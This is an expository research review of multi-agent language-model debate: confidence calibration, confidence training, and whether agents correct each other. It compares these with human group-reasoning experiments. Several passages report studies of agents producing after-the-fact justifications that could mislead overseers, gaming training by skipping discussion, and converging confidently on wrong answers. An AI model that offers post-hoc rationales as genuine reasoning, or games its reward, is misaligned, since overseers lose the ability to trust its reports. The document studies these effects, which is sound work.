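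Across both pairs and all four benchmarks, each agent became more accurate when it saw calibrated confidences, by about 3 points on average. This is the strongest evidence here that agents can use confidences while they debate, but it doesn't separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the instruction to pay attention to them.

Lin and Hooi also looked at disagreements in which one agent was right and the agents differed in confidence. The table shows how often the correct agent was the more confident one when GPT-4o-mini debated Phi-4 on MMLU. This would happen 50% of the time by chance.

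| Token-based confidence | First answers | One round later | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 61% | 27% | 80.1% |
| Platt scaling | 67% | 57% | 83.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 68% | 59% | 83.3% |

This pair scored 80.5% without sharing confidences, so sharing uncalibrated ones did not raise the score. Even with calibration, the wrong agent was more confident in about a third of the first disagreements. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the correct agent was more confident in 55% to 66% of first disagreements and in 49% to 55% a round later.

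The drop after one round can be explained by which disagreements remain. When a confident and correct agent persuades its partner, their disagreement is no longer counted. The remaining disagreements are disproportionately ones where the wrong agent is more confident or the agents don't respond to each other's confidence. A program that waits until the end and then follows the more confident agent is therefore using confidence in the cases where it works worst.

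Seeing each other's confidence may have helped the agents more in these debates than in those of Wu or Nguyen and their colleagues because these agents had different strengths and calibration made their confidence scores comparable. Nguyen and colleagues' agents were copies of one model and received uncalibrated scores. The studies also used different tasks and instructions, so this explanation is a guess.

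### Training agents to use confidence

Agents may ignore the confidence another agent states, even when it is well calibrated. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained small models both to state calibrated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, and to take into account the confidence other agents state.

A model was taught to express confidence through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The reward is proportional to log *w* when the answer is right and log(1 − *w*) when it is wrong, where *w* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Both logarithms are negative, so the reward is a penalty, and it is smallest on average when the stated confidence matches the model's chance of being right. For an agent that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.61 if it says 70%, 0.69 if it says 50% and 0.76 if it says 90%.

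On a set of hard questions, the training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 26 to 17 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 22 to 15 for Qwen2.5-7B. The models were still poorly calibrated, but their confidence was a better guide to which answers were right. When one right and one wrong Qwen answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 75% of the time, up from 58%. Measuring confidence by asking the same question repeatedly raised this to about 85%, but it requires many more answers.

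Zhu and colleagues then trained the models to revise their answers after reading other agents' responses and confidences, rewarding correct answers and suitable stated confidence. During this training, the models started to skip the discussion and give only a final answer, so the researchers also rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". This makes agents mention each other, but it can't ensure that they have considered each other's reasons.

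The theory behind the method extends Choi and colleagues' model, in which agents count answers and debate leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged. In the extension, each answer adds its confidence to the count instead of 1. In the earlier example, an agent has a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and its three peers are each right two thirds of the time. Suppose right answers come with 80% confidence and wrong answers with 40%, or the reverse.

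| Peers that are right | How often this happens | Agent's new chance of being right, if every answer counts equally | If right answers have higher confidence | If wrong answers have higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/27 | 83% | 81% | 76% |
| 2 | 12/27 | 67% | 72% | 61% |
| 1 | 6/27 | 50% | 61% | 48% |
| 0 | 1/27 | 33% | 48% | 37% |
| Average | | 66.7% | 71.4% | 61.7% |

The agent starts with a 66.7% chance of being right. If right answers are stated with more confidence than wrong ones, debate raises this chance on average, and each further round raises it again if the pattern continues. If wrong answers are stated with more confidence, debate makes the agent less accurate. If all answers are stated with the same confidence, however high, its expected accuracy doesn't change.

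The upward drift therefore depends more on whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than on whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In simple cases like this one, it is enough for right answers to have higher confidence on average, but this may not be enough if their confidences vary widely. The model also assumes that agents weight each other's answers by confidence, which the second stage of training is meant to teach them.

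In debates among five copies, the trained agents beat a majority vote of untrained ones in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 1.9 points on average. But the trained agents had also practised choosing right answers, so part of the gain may not come from the confidence training. A fairer comparison is with agents trained to choose the best answer without a reward for confidence. When both started from deliberately varied first answers, those rewarded for confidence did better in 15 of 16 cases, by 1.6 points on average. Several of the test sets overlap, so these comparisons are not all independent.

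### Confidence that rises during an argument

Even confidence that starts out accurate can become misleading as agents argue. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) ran 60 debates in which two models argued opposite sides of a policy question. After each of three speeches, each model privately stated its chance of winning.

Only one side can win a debate, so two well-calibrated debaters should average 50% confidence in winning. The models averaged 72.9% before seeing any opposing argument and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at least 75% sure of winning. Human college debaters in an earlier study also overestimated their chances, putting them at about 65% on average.

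Differences in ability can't explain the increase. When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%. Asking the models to consider why their opponent might win kept the increase to about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%.

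These models had to defend an assigned side, and they estimated whether they would win, not whether a factual answer was correct. In multi-agent debate, agents can change their answers, and a rise in confidence is justified if the answers become more accurate. The policy debates still show that a model can become more confident just by arguing for its position.

Lin and Hooi calibrated confidences on the agents' first answers and then applied the same calibration in later rounds. If the answers an agent gives with 80% confidence are right more or less often after debate than before, this calibration will be wrong in the later rounds, when the agents are trying to settle their disagreements. Fitting a separate calibration for each round would fix this, as long as the designer has enough questions with known answers.

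### Using confidences after a debate

After a debate, the agents' answers are no longer independent, so the voting rule that is ideal for independent answers makes the group overconfident. If two agents are each 80% confident in the same answer, the rule still combines this into 94%, as if they had relied on separate evidence.

Elahi and colleagues measured this overcounting in 30 pairs of open models. They multiplied the total weight by a discount and chose the discount that made the group's confidence most accurate on questions with known answers. A discount of 1 would mean the independence assumption was right. The best discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At that median, the two agents at 80% give a group confidence of 86%. The discount roughly halved the average gap between the group's confidence and its accuracy, from 10 or 11 percentage points to about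 6.

For two agents, this discount never changes which answer wins. To avoid corruptions, Elahi and colleagues instead replaced an agent's first answer with its new one only if the agent's confidence had risen by more than a fitted threshold during the debate. The program then chose the more confident agent's answer.

Compared with the better agent answering alone, ordinary debate lowered performance by 3 to 8 points on four of the five benchmarks and raised it by about 4 points on the fifth, a set of college-level questions from MMLU. With the threshold and stated confidences, the losses were below 1 point and the gain on MMLU was 3.4 points. The threshold has to be fitted for each agent because some increase in confidence may come from the argument itself.

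Comparing confidences only after the debate helped much less. When the program ignored the first answers and took the more confident agent's final answer, the results stayed within a point of ordinary debate. By then the agents had abandoned many right answers, and comparing their final confidences couldn't recover them.

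## When do arguments correct errors in human groups?

Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people answer that we can't tell, because they haven't been told whether Linda is married.

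People learn from this argument even though it adds no facts to the puzzle and so would teach an ideal reasoner nothing. That makes puzzles like this a good way to study what sharing a rationale can do that sharing an answer or a confidence level can't.

### One printed argument

People with the right answer often sound more confident than people without it, so in an ordinary discussion it is hard to tell whether the argument or the confidence persuaded the others. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) separated the two by having people solve a problem alone and then read an argument that an earlier participant had given for a different answer. The argument contained no phrases expressing confidence or doubt, such as "it's obvious" or "I guess".

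The first experiment used three short problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Later experiments used the marriage puzzle.

| Problems | Wrong answers corrected after an argument for the right one | Right answers given up after an argument for the wrong one |
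|---|---|---|
| Three short problems | 18 of 40 (45%) | 0 of 35 |
| Marriage puzzle | 65 of 166 (39%) | 0 of 19 |
| Marriage puzzle, arguments picked at random | 41 of 83 (49%) | 0 of 20 |

The arguments produced many corrections and no corruptions, but the last column has only 74 cases, so the corruption rate could still be a few percent. On the marriage puzzle, 62 of the 65 people who switched could then explain why the answer was yes, which means few were simply deferring.

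Trouche and colleagues also changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person. In this version we can't tell, and the argument for "yes" is no longer valid. It persuaded only 1 of 26 people who had answered correctly, so its wording alone can't explain why it persuaded people on the original question.

People's confidence had little to do with whether an argument corrected their error. Those who gave the usual wrong answer to the marriage puzzle were on average 75% confident, not far below the 85% of those who were right. After they read a sound argument against their answer, 42% of the more confident half changed their minds, as did 36% of the less confident half. Over half of those who were wrong kept their answer.

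### From one argument to a discussion

People in a discussion can rephrase arguments and answer objections, but they can also hear who sounds sure. Trouche and colleagues gave the marriage puzzle to students in Switzerland, first alone and then in groups of three to five. The share of right answers rose from 22% to 63%. Of the 22 groups they analysed, 11 had at least one member who had solved the puzzle alone, and all 11 ended with the right answer. In five of these groups, a single member convinced peers who all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four, the most confident member had been wrong.

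That perfect record depends partly on the exclusion of one group. A member of this group had the right answer, but the group didn't adopt it because its members thought a widow might count as neither married nor unmarried. The researchers left the group out because its members had understood the logic.

Afterwards, each student tried two new puzzles with a similar structure, one of which really couldn't be decided. Of the 55 students whose groups had found the right answer, 31 solved both. Someone who had only copied the group's answer would probably not have solved both, so most of these students had learned how to solve such puzzles, but some may just have accepted the group's answer without understanding it.

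Earlier studies found a larger role for confidence. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, also found that confidence influenced groups more than correctness did, partly because the only member with the right answer often kept quiet if unsure of it.

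Trouche and colleagues suggest that some of those people had guessed correctly on multiple-choice questions and so had no argument to offer. In their own group experiments, they counted an answer as right only if it came with a correct justification. Their results therefore apply to groups in which someone understands the solution, a stricter condition than someone having the right answer.

Even understanding the solution may not be enough. In an experiment with 151 French schoolchildren, one problem described a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. The collector pays €140 and receives €160, so the profit is €20. Many children answered €10, apparently because they counted buying the stamp back at a higher price as a loss that cancelled the first gain.

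| | Two other arithmetic problems | Stamp problem |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with a correct member that ended right | 14 of 15 | 8 of 13 |
| The same, when members with wrong answers were more confident on average | 9 of 10 | 1 of 4 |

The numbers are small, but confidence often seems to have mattered more than correctness on the stamp problem. The children who were right could add and subtract the payments, but they may not have been able to say what was wrong with the other calculation. If so, when the rival answer is attractive, a rationale has to show where that answer goes wrong as well as derive its own.

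### Showing answers or discussing them

In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) compared discussing answers with only sharing them. They put 226 students in Lyon into 12 groups of 11 to 25 and gave them the marriage puzzle and the bat-and-ball problem. Everyone first worked alone for about five minutes. Students in six of the groups could then talk to their neighbours, while those in the other six could only look at their neighbours' answers. All of them wrote down their current answer every minute.

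In the groups that talked, the odds of a right answer to the marriage puzzle grew about 2.5-fold each minute at first, while in the silent groups they hardly changed. On the bat-and-ball problem, the odds also grew about 2.5-fold a minute with discussion, but only about 1.2-fold without it, which was no faster than when the students had worked alone. The right answer spread through one group from 2 of its 14 members and through another from 3 of 24. But in one discussion group where nobody had the right answer to begin with, nobody reached it.

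For an argument to spread this way, the people it convinces must be able to convince others. Claidière and colleagues tested this with a written relay. A participant who had switched to the right answer wrote an argument for it, the next participant read that argument, and so on for eight generations. The arguments did not become measurably less persuasive.

People seemed to rebuild the argument rather than memorise it. Some participants read only an incomplete argument, such as a remark that Linda's marital status makes no difference. Incomplete arguments persuaded 22% of those who had been wrong, compared with 50% for complete arguments. But 18 of the 26 people persuaded by an incomplete argument then wrote a complete one of their own.

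Two more experiments tested whether people would accept the right answer because a majority held it or because an authority vouched for it. The table covers only people who first gave the usual wrong answer to the marriage puzzle.

| What they received | Share who switched to the right answer |
|---|---|
| A report that 45 of 50 people had answered "yes" | 0% |
| The same report, with an argument for each answer | 62% |
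| A report that only 5 of 50 had answered "yes", with an argument for each answer | 47% |
| The experimenters' statement that "yes" was right | 39% |
| The same statement, with an argument | 78% |

The arguments made a large difference, but the size of the majority had no significant effect. The first row differs from the research on estimates, where people readily moved towards each other's numbers, probably because people estimating a quantity usually know they are guessing, whereas most people who get this puzzle wrong think they have solved it.

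Answers accepted on authority were hard to pass on. Of the 22 people who accepted the answer on the experimenters' word alone, only 7 could give a correct argument for it. When another 28 people read "The experimenters told us that was the right answer" as a fellow participant's reason, 4 switched, and none of those 4 could explain the answer.

Claidière and colleagues also modelled how far a correct argument would spread if 10% of each new generation found it unaided. Suppose everyone else reads *n* arguments from the previous generation, and a correct one among them convinces the reader with probability *t*. If nobody ever abandons a right answer, the share *p* of people with the correct argument settles where

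$$p = 0.1 + 0.9\,t\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^n\bigr]$$

When *t* is 50%, the share settles at 18% if people read one argument each and at 49% if they read three. It can't exceed 55% however many they read, because reading more arguments makes people more likely to come across a correct one but doesn't help them understand it.

### When one correct member is enough

In 1986, the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis set out conditions that make an answer demonstrable, meaning that a group member who has it can prove it to the others within a system of ideas they all accept, such as arithmetic. Two of the conditions are that members who are wrong know enough to recognise a correct solution, and that the member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

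When these conditions hold, one correct member is enough, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". When an answer is harder to demonstrate, the correct member may need an ally, or even a majority. The number of correct members a group needs greatly affects its chance of success. Suppose each of five people has a 30% chance of solving a problem alone.

| Correct members the group needs | Chance that the group gets it right |
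|---|---|
| One | 83% |
| Two | 47% |
| Three (a majority) | 16% |

Where Lozano-Pérez was born is not demonstrable from memory, but a source that everyone can open would make it so.

Sometimes nobody in the group has the concepts needed to recognise the right answer. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Levin and Druyan in which 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after discussing it. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and the speed of rotation, which the children had probably never learned. Given what they knew, the best arguments may have favoured the wrong answer.

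Even when logic alone can settle a question, discussion doesn't always lead a group to the right answer. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi (2025) had Argentine students judge whether conclusions followed from their premises, first alone and then in small groups. Accuracy rose from 71% to 78% with factual content, and from 67% to 77% with arguments for and against abortion. But the groups did poorly on factual arguments that were invalid but had a believable conclusion, such as "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers." On these, accuracy was 51% alone and 44% in groups, though the drop was not statistically significant. Group members who all believe a conclusion already have little reason to look for a flaw in the argument.

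The data only weakly support Massolo and Traversi's conclusion that truth wins on factual content and the majority wins on abortion. On factual content, the truth-wins rule, under which one correct member is enough, fitted 79% of group answers, but a rule requiring two correct members fitted 77%. A lone correct member prevailed in 27% of cases on factual content, compared with 7 of 17 (41%) on abortion. Truth-wins seems to fit the factual answers mainly because most groups already had several correct members.

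### Averaging the conclusions of several groups

People can reason about many factual questions that they can't answer by proof. For example, they can estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower from how many storeys it would have and how tall a storey is. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) put eight such questions to 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. People first wrote down their own estimates, then formed groups of five to discuss four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, they answered all eight questions again individually.

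The main analysis covers 280 groups with complete answers. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first estimates. Revising estimates without discussion can't explain this, since it reduced the crowd's error by less than 3% on the four questions that people hadn't discussed.

Navajas and colleagues tested whether the groups had simply discarded wild guesses or followed their most confident member. They calculated what each group would have answered under seven such rules, including taking the median, weighting estimates by confidence and copying the most confident person. The groups' real answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the seven rules. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants rated six descriptions of how they had reached agreement, and "We shared arguments and reasoned together" got the highest rating.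 But following people who sounded confident came second, and people may not know what swayed them.

Part of the advantage came from keeping the groups separate. Discussion made the members of a group more alike but pushed the groups further apart, so their errors could still offset each other. Averaging revised individual estimates that each came from a different group gave 26% less error than averaging the same number from whole groups. The average of five such estimates was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. For multi-agent debate, this suggests running several small debates with no communication between them and combining their results, instead of running one large debate.

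### Why discussion can make groups more extreme

Navajas and colleagues link the growing distance between groups to group polarisation, the tendency of a group to move further in the direction its members already favoured. People who mildly support a plan may support it strongly after talking it over. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making* notes that a group's decision can be more extreme than any member's initial position.

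Psychologists have two main explanations for why discussion can push like-minded groups further in the direction they already lean. According to persuasive-arguments theory, members who lean the same way mostly know arguments for that side, so discussion gives each of them new reasons to lean further. According to social comparison theory, people want to be at least as committed as their peers to what the group values, so they shift when they learn where the others stand. Social comparison would work even if members shared only their answers, but the persuasive-arguments mechanism requires them to share reasons.

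*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* tested a case where the two theories make opposite predictions. The experiments, which used 455 undergraduates in all, put two opposed subgroups together. The gap between the subgroups should grow if people compare themselves mainly with their own side, but shrink if arguments matter more, because each side hears reasons it didn't know. The gap shrank greatly, though the groups also showed a little of the usual polarisation.

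Researchers disagreed about how much social comparison explains once the effect of arguments is accounted for. Sanders and Baron held in 1977 that arguments mainly help along shifts that comparison motivates. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* disputes this and maintains that arguments alone are an adequate explanation. Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments concluded that both processes contribute, with arguments usually having the larger effect.

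So exchanging reasons can polarise a group as well as correct it, but becoming more extreme isn't always a mistake. Group members, like agents who have read different articles, should become surer when they pool independent arguments, but not when they all knew the same arguments beforehand.

People don't reliably tell whether a group has become more confident because of new reasons or because its members repeated old ones. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members stated their own view and how often they heard others'. Repeating a view made people's attitudes more extreme, especially in groups whose members reused each other's arguments. Such a group can become more confident without anyone offering a new reason.

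Mercier and Landemore (2012), in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, propose one theory to explain why discussion sometimes corrects people and sometimes polarises them. They argue that reasoning evolved for persuading others and for judging their attempts to persuade. People therefore mostly find arguments for their own side, but are much less biased when they evaluate someone else's. When a group disagrees, each side checks the other's one-sided arguments, but in a like-minded group everyone argues for the same conclusion and nobody has a motive to test the arguments.

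Their evidence includes a 1989 experiment by Sniezek and Henry in which groups of three estimated how many Americans die of various causes. Nearly a third of the groups did better than their best member, and groups whose members had disagreed more at the start did best. The prediction doesn't depend on the evolutionary explanation, which is harder to test.

### When discussion makes crowds wiser

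Polarisation experiments measure how far attitudes move, not whether answers become more accurate. *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) measured accuracy in large groups, where losing independent opinions should do the most harm. At a French science festival, 1,958 people in 33 groups worked on one problem each. They thought alone for five minutes, then talked with their neighbours.

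| Problem | Individual answers before and after discussion | Group answers |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage puzzle | 12% right, then 84% | Across both puzzles, the majority was right in 2 of 13 groups before and in all 13 after |
| Bat-and-ball problem (with a baguette and a sweet) | 41% right, then 91% | |
| Lifts in the Empire State Building (73) | Average error of 55, then 48 | The mean improved in all six groups |
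| Goals in the 2010 World Cup (145) | Average error of 96, then 52 | The mean improved in two groups and worsened in two |

Discussion helped individuals on all four problems and did not consistently make the group's answer worse on any of them. Results on the two factual questions differed because of people's initial guesses. Nearly everyone had guessed too few lifts, and discussion raised the whole group's guesses. The guesses about goals were spread around a mean that discussion didn't bring closer to the truth. Individuals therefore improved only by giving up extreme guesses, which averaging had already largely cancelled out.

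In nine of the ten groups with factual questions, people moved more towards the right answer than towards the group's earlier average. Mercier and Claidière infer that arguments drew people towards the truth. The result counts against simple conformity, but someone who remembered the right figure, or just sounded well informed, could have had the same effect without giving any argument. The festival had no groups that saw answers without discussing them, so its results can't separate these explanations, whereas the Lyon experiment's could.

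The case for discussion is therefore strongest for puzzles with demonstrable answers, and good but less certain for factual estimates. Mercier and Claidière also asked two questions with no right answer, including how much compensation someone should get for losing a little finger at work, but they drew no firm conclusions from the replies.

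## Does sharing reasoning help language agents correct each other?

When people read a sound argument against their answer to a logic puzzle, they often correct the answer, and in experiments hardly anyone gave up a right answer because of a bad argument. Language agents also respond strongly to each other's arguments, but in most experiments this makes them agree more without making them much more accurate. They do better when each agent has to examine a particular peer's reasoning, or when they have practiced judging competing solutions during training.

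### Reasoning moves agents more than answers do

Batra and colleagues measured how much of a message's influence comes from its reasoning. They ran debates among three copies of the same model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B) on 2,400 questions about knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and whether to refuse risky requests. When an agent's first answer differed from a peer's, the researchers measured how each of the four versions of the peer's message described earlier changed the probabilities the agent gave to its own answer and to the peer's.

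The results are in logits, which measure odds on a logarithmic scale. A shift of 1 logit towards the peer's answer multiplies the odds of that answer, relative to the agent's own, by about 2.7. The table gives the average shifts for Qwen. The last column applies them to an agent that starts with 80% probability on its own answer and 20% on its peer's.

| What the agent reads | Shift towards the peer's answer | Odds multiplied by | New probability of the peer's answer |
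|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.59 logits | 1.8 | 31% |
| Reasoning only | 1.31 logits | 3.7 | 48% |
| Full message | 1.95 logits | 7.0 | 64% |

Reasoning accounts for 69% of the sum of the two separate effects for Qwen and 60% for Gemma. For Llama, Batra and colleagues report this share only for questions about values, where it was 66%.

These shares may overstate the role of the reasoning, since it can reveal the answer. If the agents were using only that answer, adding the final line should have changed little. On Qwen, adding it had about as much effect as sharing the answer alone. On Gemma, the full message had less effect than the sum of its two parts, as we would expect if they overlap, but on Llama it had more, so the exact split depends on the model.

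### Why influence is not the same as correction

A message can change many answers without making them more accurate. Suppose an agent and a peer disagree on 100 questions, and each is right on half of them.

| How the agent responds | Switches when the peer is right | Switches when the peer is wrong | Corrections | Corruptions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely persuaded, can't tell good messages from bad | 20% | 20% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
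| Often persuaded, can't tell good messages from bad | 60% | 60% | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Less often persuaded, but mostly by good messages | 40% | 20% | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The second agent changes its answer three times as often as the first, but is no more accurate. The third changes its answer half as often as the second and gains 10 right answers. Rationales help only if the agent accepts arguments for right answers more often than arguments for wrong ones.

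The shift of 1.31 logits doesn't show whether sharing reasoning helps agents correct each other. It measures movement towards the peer's answer whether that answer is right or wrong, and 700 of the 2,400 questions have no reference answer. Reasoning can therefore account for most of a message's influence without providing most of the information about which answer is true. This seems especially likely among copies of one model, because they write equally fluent arguments for right and wrong answers, and a copy that shares the misconception behind a bad argument will have trouble spotting it.

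The results of whole debates are more informative. Batra and colleagues compared three rounds of debate with reflection and with a vote on the agents' first answers. They used only questions on which every agent gave a readable answer.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (not significant) | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity after debate, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

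The small gain over voting combines larger gains and losses on different kinds of questions. With Llama, debate raised accuracy on the safety questions from 73.9% to 78.1% but lowered it on knowledge questions from 75.7% to 71.6%. A breakdown for Qwen shows a 15-point gain over the vote on mathematics and advanced exam questions, and no gain elsewhere. However, when all answers were readable, Qwen's accuracy on knowledge questions as a whole rose by only 1.1 points. Much of the 15-point gain therefore probably comes from unreadable first answers, which count against the vote.

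The agents mostly settled on the majority's first answer. Groups that split two to one became unanimous more than twice as often in debate as in reflection, where agents revised alone, and in 73% to 83% of these cases they adopted the original majority's answer. When the first majority was wrong, all three agents ended up giving that wrong answer 76% of the time in debate for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama in reflection.

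More rounds strengthened the agreement. After twelve rounds on questions that had initially divided the agents, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups whose agents revised alone. Three debating agents were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, and three agents revising alone were equivalent to between 1.70 and 2.10.

### Agents often decide before they write their reasons

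An agent in a debate usually writes out its reasoning before it gives a new answer, so we might expect it to weigh its peers' arguments in that reasoning. Batra and colleagues tested this on cases where an agent had changed its answer after reasoning. They made the agent answer immediately after reading its peers' messages, without reasoning first, and checked whether this answer already matched the new one.

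| | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two thirds of the answer changes during debate, the agent would have given its new answer before writing any of its own reasoning. In reflection, where the agent had nothing new to read, its answer more often changed as it wrote.

Two further tests on Qwen replaced the agent's own reasoning with other text before it answered. Repeating a neutral sentence to the same length made little difference. Reasoning about an unrelated question reduced the gap between debate and reflection from 43 to 4.6 percentage points. Batra and colleagues take this to mean that text that only looks like reasoning doesn't preserve the effect. But the gap narrowed mostly because the share of matching answers under reflection rose from 22% to 48%, and it isn't clear why unrelated reasoning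 would cause that.

An agent that decides early may still decide carefully, since a model can detect a flaw in its own answer while it reads a peer's working. The test measures when the agent decides, but not how good the decision is. It suggests that agents asked to explain their revisions may justify a decision they have already made, which could also mislead an overseer who reads the explanation.

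### Who seems to have written the message

An argument influences an agent more when it is labelled as the agent's own than when it is labelled as a peer's. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on the agent's previous response and a peer's response. Labelling a response as the agent's own shifted the agent towards it by 0.75 logits on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma, which multiplies the odds in its favour by between 2 and 4. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt shifted the agents by less than 0.04 logits.

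This preference has no good basis when the agents are copies of one model, because a copy's answer is as likely to be right as the agent's own before anyone has examined the arguments. The preference keeps an agent from changing some right answers to wrong ones, but it also makes corrections harder to accept.

Agents made better use of a stated track record. In another test, the prompt described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, and described the peer's record on similar questions as strong, poor or unknown.

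| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a poor record to a strong one | 0.56 logits | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| From member of the public to professor | 0.08 logits | 0.01 | 0.79 |

All three models gave more weight to a peer's past accuracy than to its job title. A peer described as a professor with a poor record persuaded them less than a peer with no description. This is reasonable, because past accuracy on similar questions is better evidence than a job title. But the experimenters invented the descriptions and the agents couldn't check them, so a false record would presumably persuade them just as well. A designer who knows how accurate each agent has really been could attach that figure to its messages, though this experiment didn't test whether doing so makes groups more accurate.

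### What happens when the reasoning is removed

If the reasoning in messages helps agents correct each other, removing it should lower their accuracy. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, tested this with two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-Instruct and the code-trained Qwen2.5-Coder. They gave problems in mathematics, general question answering and code to five systems of three agents each. GPT-4o labelled each sentence the agents wrote as an answer, reasoning, verification, a reference to another agent, or a statement that the answer was unchanged. Chun and Ahmed then replaced all sentences of one category with a placeholder before the next agent read the message. Masking random text of the same length instead changed accuracy by at most about 1 point.

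Their paper concludes that removing reasoning "consistently degrades performance". Their own results for mathematics are much less consistent.

| System | Coder, full messages | Coder, reasoning masked | Instruct, full messages | Instruct, reasoning masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents answer in turn | 32.6% | 48.1% | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| Planner, solver and reviewer | 59.2% | 43.3% | 59.9% | 41.2% |
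| Proposer and critic, with a judge | 60.1% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 56.4% |
| Group revises until most agree | 76.6% | 85.1% | 63.0% | 61.7% |
| Group revises, then votes | 77.5% | 83.2% | 62.9% | 61.2% |

Chun and Ahmed made 30 comparisons, covering five systems, three kinds of task and two models. Masking the reasoning raised accuracy in 13 comparisons and lowered it in 17. Seven of the changes were statistically significant, and four of those were improvements. When Chun and Ahmed pooled individual problems, however, masking the reasoning turned right answers wrong more often than it turned wrong answers right, so the reasoning may have helped slightly overall.

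Only the system with a planner, a solver and a reviewer did worse on every task with both models when reasoning was masked. Its planner has to write instructions without giving an answer, so masking the planner's reasoning leaves the solver with almost nothing to follow. This system is the least like a debate, and its results show that an agent needs its instructions but provide little evidence about whether peers correct each other's errors. In the two systems closest to ordinary debate, where a group revises together, masking reasoning raised the Coder model's mathematics scores by 6 to 8 points and lowered the Instruct model's by 1 to 2.

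Masking the answers raised accuracy in 25 of the 30 comparisons, but this is weak evidence that agents should share reasoning without the answer, because the working usually still contained the result. In one example, the experimenters masked a line giving the answer as $90 but left the calculation "$30 x 3 = $90" in place. The largest improvements also came where identical agents answered in turn. In that system, the Coder model solved 33% of the mathematics problems, compared with 77% in a group. Something other than its mathematical ability must have held it back, perhaps the format of its answers, and masking may have helped by removing that obstacle.

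The figures for the other categories are harder to trust. Masking statements that an answer was unchanged appears to raise one system's accuracy on code from 35% to 100%, although fewer than 1% of its messages contained such a statement. The table also shows two scores of 100% on general questions after verification was masked. These scores may cover only the problems whose messages contained something to mask, in which case they shouldn't be compared with the scores for full messages.

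Chun and Ahmed then required agents to include reasoning, verification and references, and reran problems that had failed. This recovered up to 86% of one set of failures, all on problems the original system had solved before the masking. Among problems that had failed both with and without masking, the average recovery ranged from 4% to 30%, depending on the model and task. Some of the recovered problems would probably have been solved on a second attempt without the new requirement, and rerunning only the failures can't show how many right answers the requirement would turn wrong.

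### When reading peers is worse than working alone

Even if sharing reasoning helps in some systems, it is only worthwhile if it helps agents more than voting or revising alone would. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* compared debate with a vote on the first answers in ten groups of three agents, each a different combination of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The agents answered, then exchanged reasoning and revised twice. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for four of the ten groups.

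| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One of each model | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

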